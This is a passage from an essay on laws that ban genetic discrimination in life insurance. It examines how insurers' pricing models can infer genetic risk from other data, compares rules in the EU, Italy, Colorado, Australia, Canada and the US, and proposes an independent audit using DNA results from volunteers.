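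Dani relies more heavily on Article 54 of the European Health Data Space Regulation, which forbids using health data to exclude people from insurance or raise their premiums. But Article 54 concerns data that organisations obtain through a new EU system for reusing health records, and it will not apply until 2029. It would stop an insurer from obtaining research data through that system and using them to price policies. It is much less clear whether the article limits what an insurer may infer from its own customers' records.

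A 2023 Italian law on past cancers is a better model for a ban on inference. Once enough time has passed since treatment ended, usually ten years, insurers may not ask about the illness, obtain information about it from other sources, or use information they already hold. Contract terms that break these rules are void. Dani plausibly reads "other sources" to include artificial intelligence. But the law doesn't cover a healthy person's genetic risk.

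Dani also suggests a way to prove a breach. If a customer disclosed no genetic information but the insurer's terms match the customer's genetic profile, a court could presume that the insurer inferred it, unless the insurer shows otherwise. This would help customers who cannot inspect the insurer's model. But the presumption would be fair only if it were limited to the part of the price that permitted reasons, such as high cholesterol, don't explain.

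A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use external consumer data, such as shopping habits and credit records, or models that rely on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits. Life insurers have also had to keep an inventory of these data and models, document their testing and assign responsibility to senior managers. A 2023 draft of more detailed testing rules would have made life insurers estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and prices across racial groups.

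Genetic information is not on Colorado's list of protected traits, and adding it would not create an effective genetic ban. Under the law, a worse outcome for a group is unfair only if it exceeds the "reasonable correlation" with the insurer's losses and costs. This test prohibits models that charge a group more than the group's claims justify. But a genetic ban is supposed to stop insurers from charging carriers more even when their claims do justify it. An insurer could pass the Colorado test because its model accurately inferred who carries a BRCA variant.

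Prince and Schwarcz identify the same weakness in disparate impact law, which American courts apply when a neutral practice harms one group more than others. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it serves a business need and that no less discriminatory alternative would work as well. An employer whose model uses proxies because they improve its predictions will usually be able to show both. GINA does not allow disparate impact claims at all.

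### Five ways to write the rule

Prince and Schwarcz consider lists of banned proxies ineffective against capable models. They suggest several alternatives that regulators could combine. The table shows how a legislature could assign the burden of proof under each approach.

| Rule | Who must prove what | How a regulator would check |
|---|---|---|
| List of banned proxies | The regulator must show that the insurer used one | Inspect the model's inputs |
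| List of approved factors | The insurer must show that it used nothing else | Recalculate prices from the approved factors alone |
| Required causal links | The insurer must explain why each factor affects claims | Have independent experts review the explanations |
| Compulsory collection of the protected trait | The insurer must record the trait, then justify differences in price | Compare prices for people with and without it |
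| Corrected model | The insurer must show that its formula averages out the forbidden variable | Rebuild the formula from independent data |

A capable model can get around a list of banned proxies by finding others. This objection is strong for traits such as race and sex, which affect much of what people do, but weaker for genes. The best-documented predictors of a rare variant are family history, blood measurements and medical care, and nobody has shown that shopping data predict one nearly as well. Banning a few medical predictors could therefore prevent much of the genetic inference that is possible today, but insurers would also lose the legitimate information those predictors contain.

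A short list of approved factors with broad categories limits even a perfect predictor. If an insurer may use only ten age bands, sex and whether the applicant smokes, it can charge at most 10 × 2 × 2, or 40, different prices, and it must charge two people the same price if they match on all three factors. Twenty yes-or-no facts, however, allow more than a million combinations, some of which may identify likely carriers. Insurers could also hide information inside an approved factor, such as a "health score" that a data company builds from thousands of variables. The law should therefore list basic facts and specify how insurers must measure them.

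But short lists give low-risk customers more reason to leave, and life insurance lacks the subsidies that keep many of them in the US health insurance market.

If the law required a causal link, insurers could not base prices on unexplained patterns in browsing data. But language models can write a plausible explanation for almost any pattern, so the regulator would need evidence that the explanation is true. Even a true explanation may justify only part of a surcharge, as in the diabetes example, so the law would have to make insurers justify the size of each surcharge too.

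Requiring insurers to collect data on a protected trait makes price differences between groups visible. This works well for sex, which insurers can record cheaply. For genes, it would require every customer to take a genetic test and disclose the result, which the ban was meant to let them keep private. The data also show only the prices the model produced, so an insurer could still hide a surcharge by balancing its average prices across groups.

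A corrected model is the only one of the five that keeps the permitted part of a surcharge and removes the rest. But it corrects only for the variables someone has specified. If a formula averages out the BRCA variants but not Lynch syndrome, which raises the risk of bowel cancer, an insurer using the model can still charge more for signs of Lynch syndrome. A regulator would have to keep a list of the variants that matter, approve each new version of the model and repeat the calculation as genetic knowledge improved.

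For life insurance, combining a short list of approved medical facts with a corrected pricing formula seems better than any single rule. The list would make genetic information harder to reconstruct, and the formula could remove much of the genetic information that the approved facts still carry. Both require measuring how prices vary with genes, which may seem to conflict with a ban on using genetic data.

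### How to test for use without breaking the ban

The conflict mostly disappears if the law distinguishes data about an applicant from research data about other people. An insurer needs an applicant's own genetic result to charge that person more for it. An auditor checking whether a model sets higher prices for carriers needs results only from a sample of volunteers, and the insurer never has to see them.

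Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an insurer infers familial hypercholesterolaemia from other data. An independent laboratory holds DNA results for a group of volunteers. An auditor runs the insurer's model on each volunteer's permitted data, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and records the price. The laboratory then compares the prices for carriers and non-carriers and publishes only the average for each group.

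The auditor should compare carriers with non-carriers who match them on the facts that the law accepts as reasons for a surcharge, such as high cholesterol, and let the model's other inputs vary. Matching people on every input would make the test useless, because a model always gives the same price for the same inputs.

If prices within each group typically vary by 40% around the average, the auditor would need about 250 carriers and 250 non-carriers to have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference in average price between the groups. About 1 person in 313 has the disorder, so finding 250 carriers among random volunteers would mean testing nearly 80,000 people. Recruiting known carriers from clinics would be far cheaper, but clinics tend to see people with very high cholesterol or many affected relatives, so the results might exaggerate how well the model recognises carriers in general.

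An insurer could also cheat by recognising the audit and giving the volunteers different prices, so the auditor should test a saved copy of the model that the insurer used for real customers. Better still, volunteers who already have policies could let the laboratory link their test results to the prices they were charged.

The Australian Act seems to allow this. Section 33H applies only when someone solicits or uses protected information about the person whose life is insured for underwriting, and an audit of past prices does not assess anyone's risk in order to decide on a policy. But the ban still applies if underwriting is only one of several reasons for collecting the information, so the purposes must stay separate. An insurer that asked its own customers for DNA results "for testing and product improvement" would be taking a serious risk. The Act also protects information generated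 in health research, even where it would otherwise fall under the exception for diagnosed diseases, which should reassure people who volunteer for such studies.

Other laws make similar distinctions. Canada's Act exempts researchers in their dealings with participants. GINA lets health insurers ask people to take genetic tests for research under strict conditions, including that taking part is voluntary and the results do not affect underwriting. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as adopted in 2024, treats systems that price life and health insurance as high-risk. It lets their developers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data would not work, and requires them to delete the data afterwards.

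A genetic ban can thus forbid insurers from holding an applicant's test results and still require them to submit their models for independent testing. The bans in Australia, Canada and Florida don't include that requirement, and neither does GINA. Regulators enforcing these laws can punish an insurer that asks for a DNA test, but they have no routine way to detect one whose model infers genetic risk from other data.
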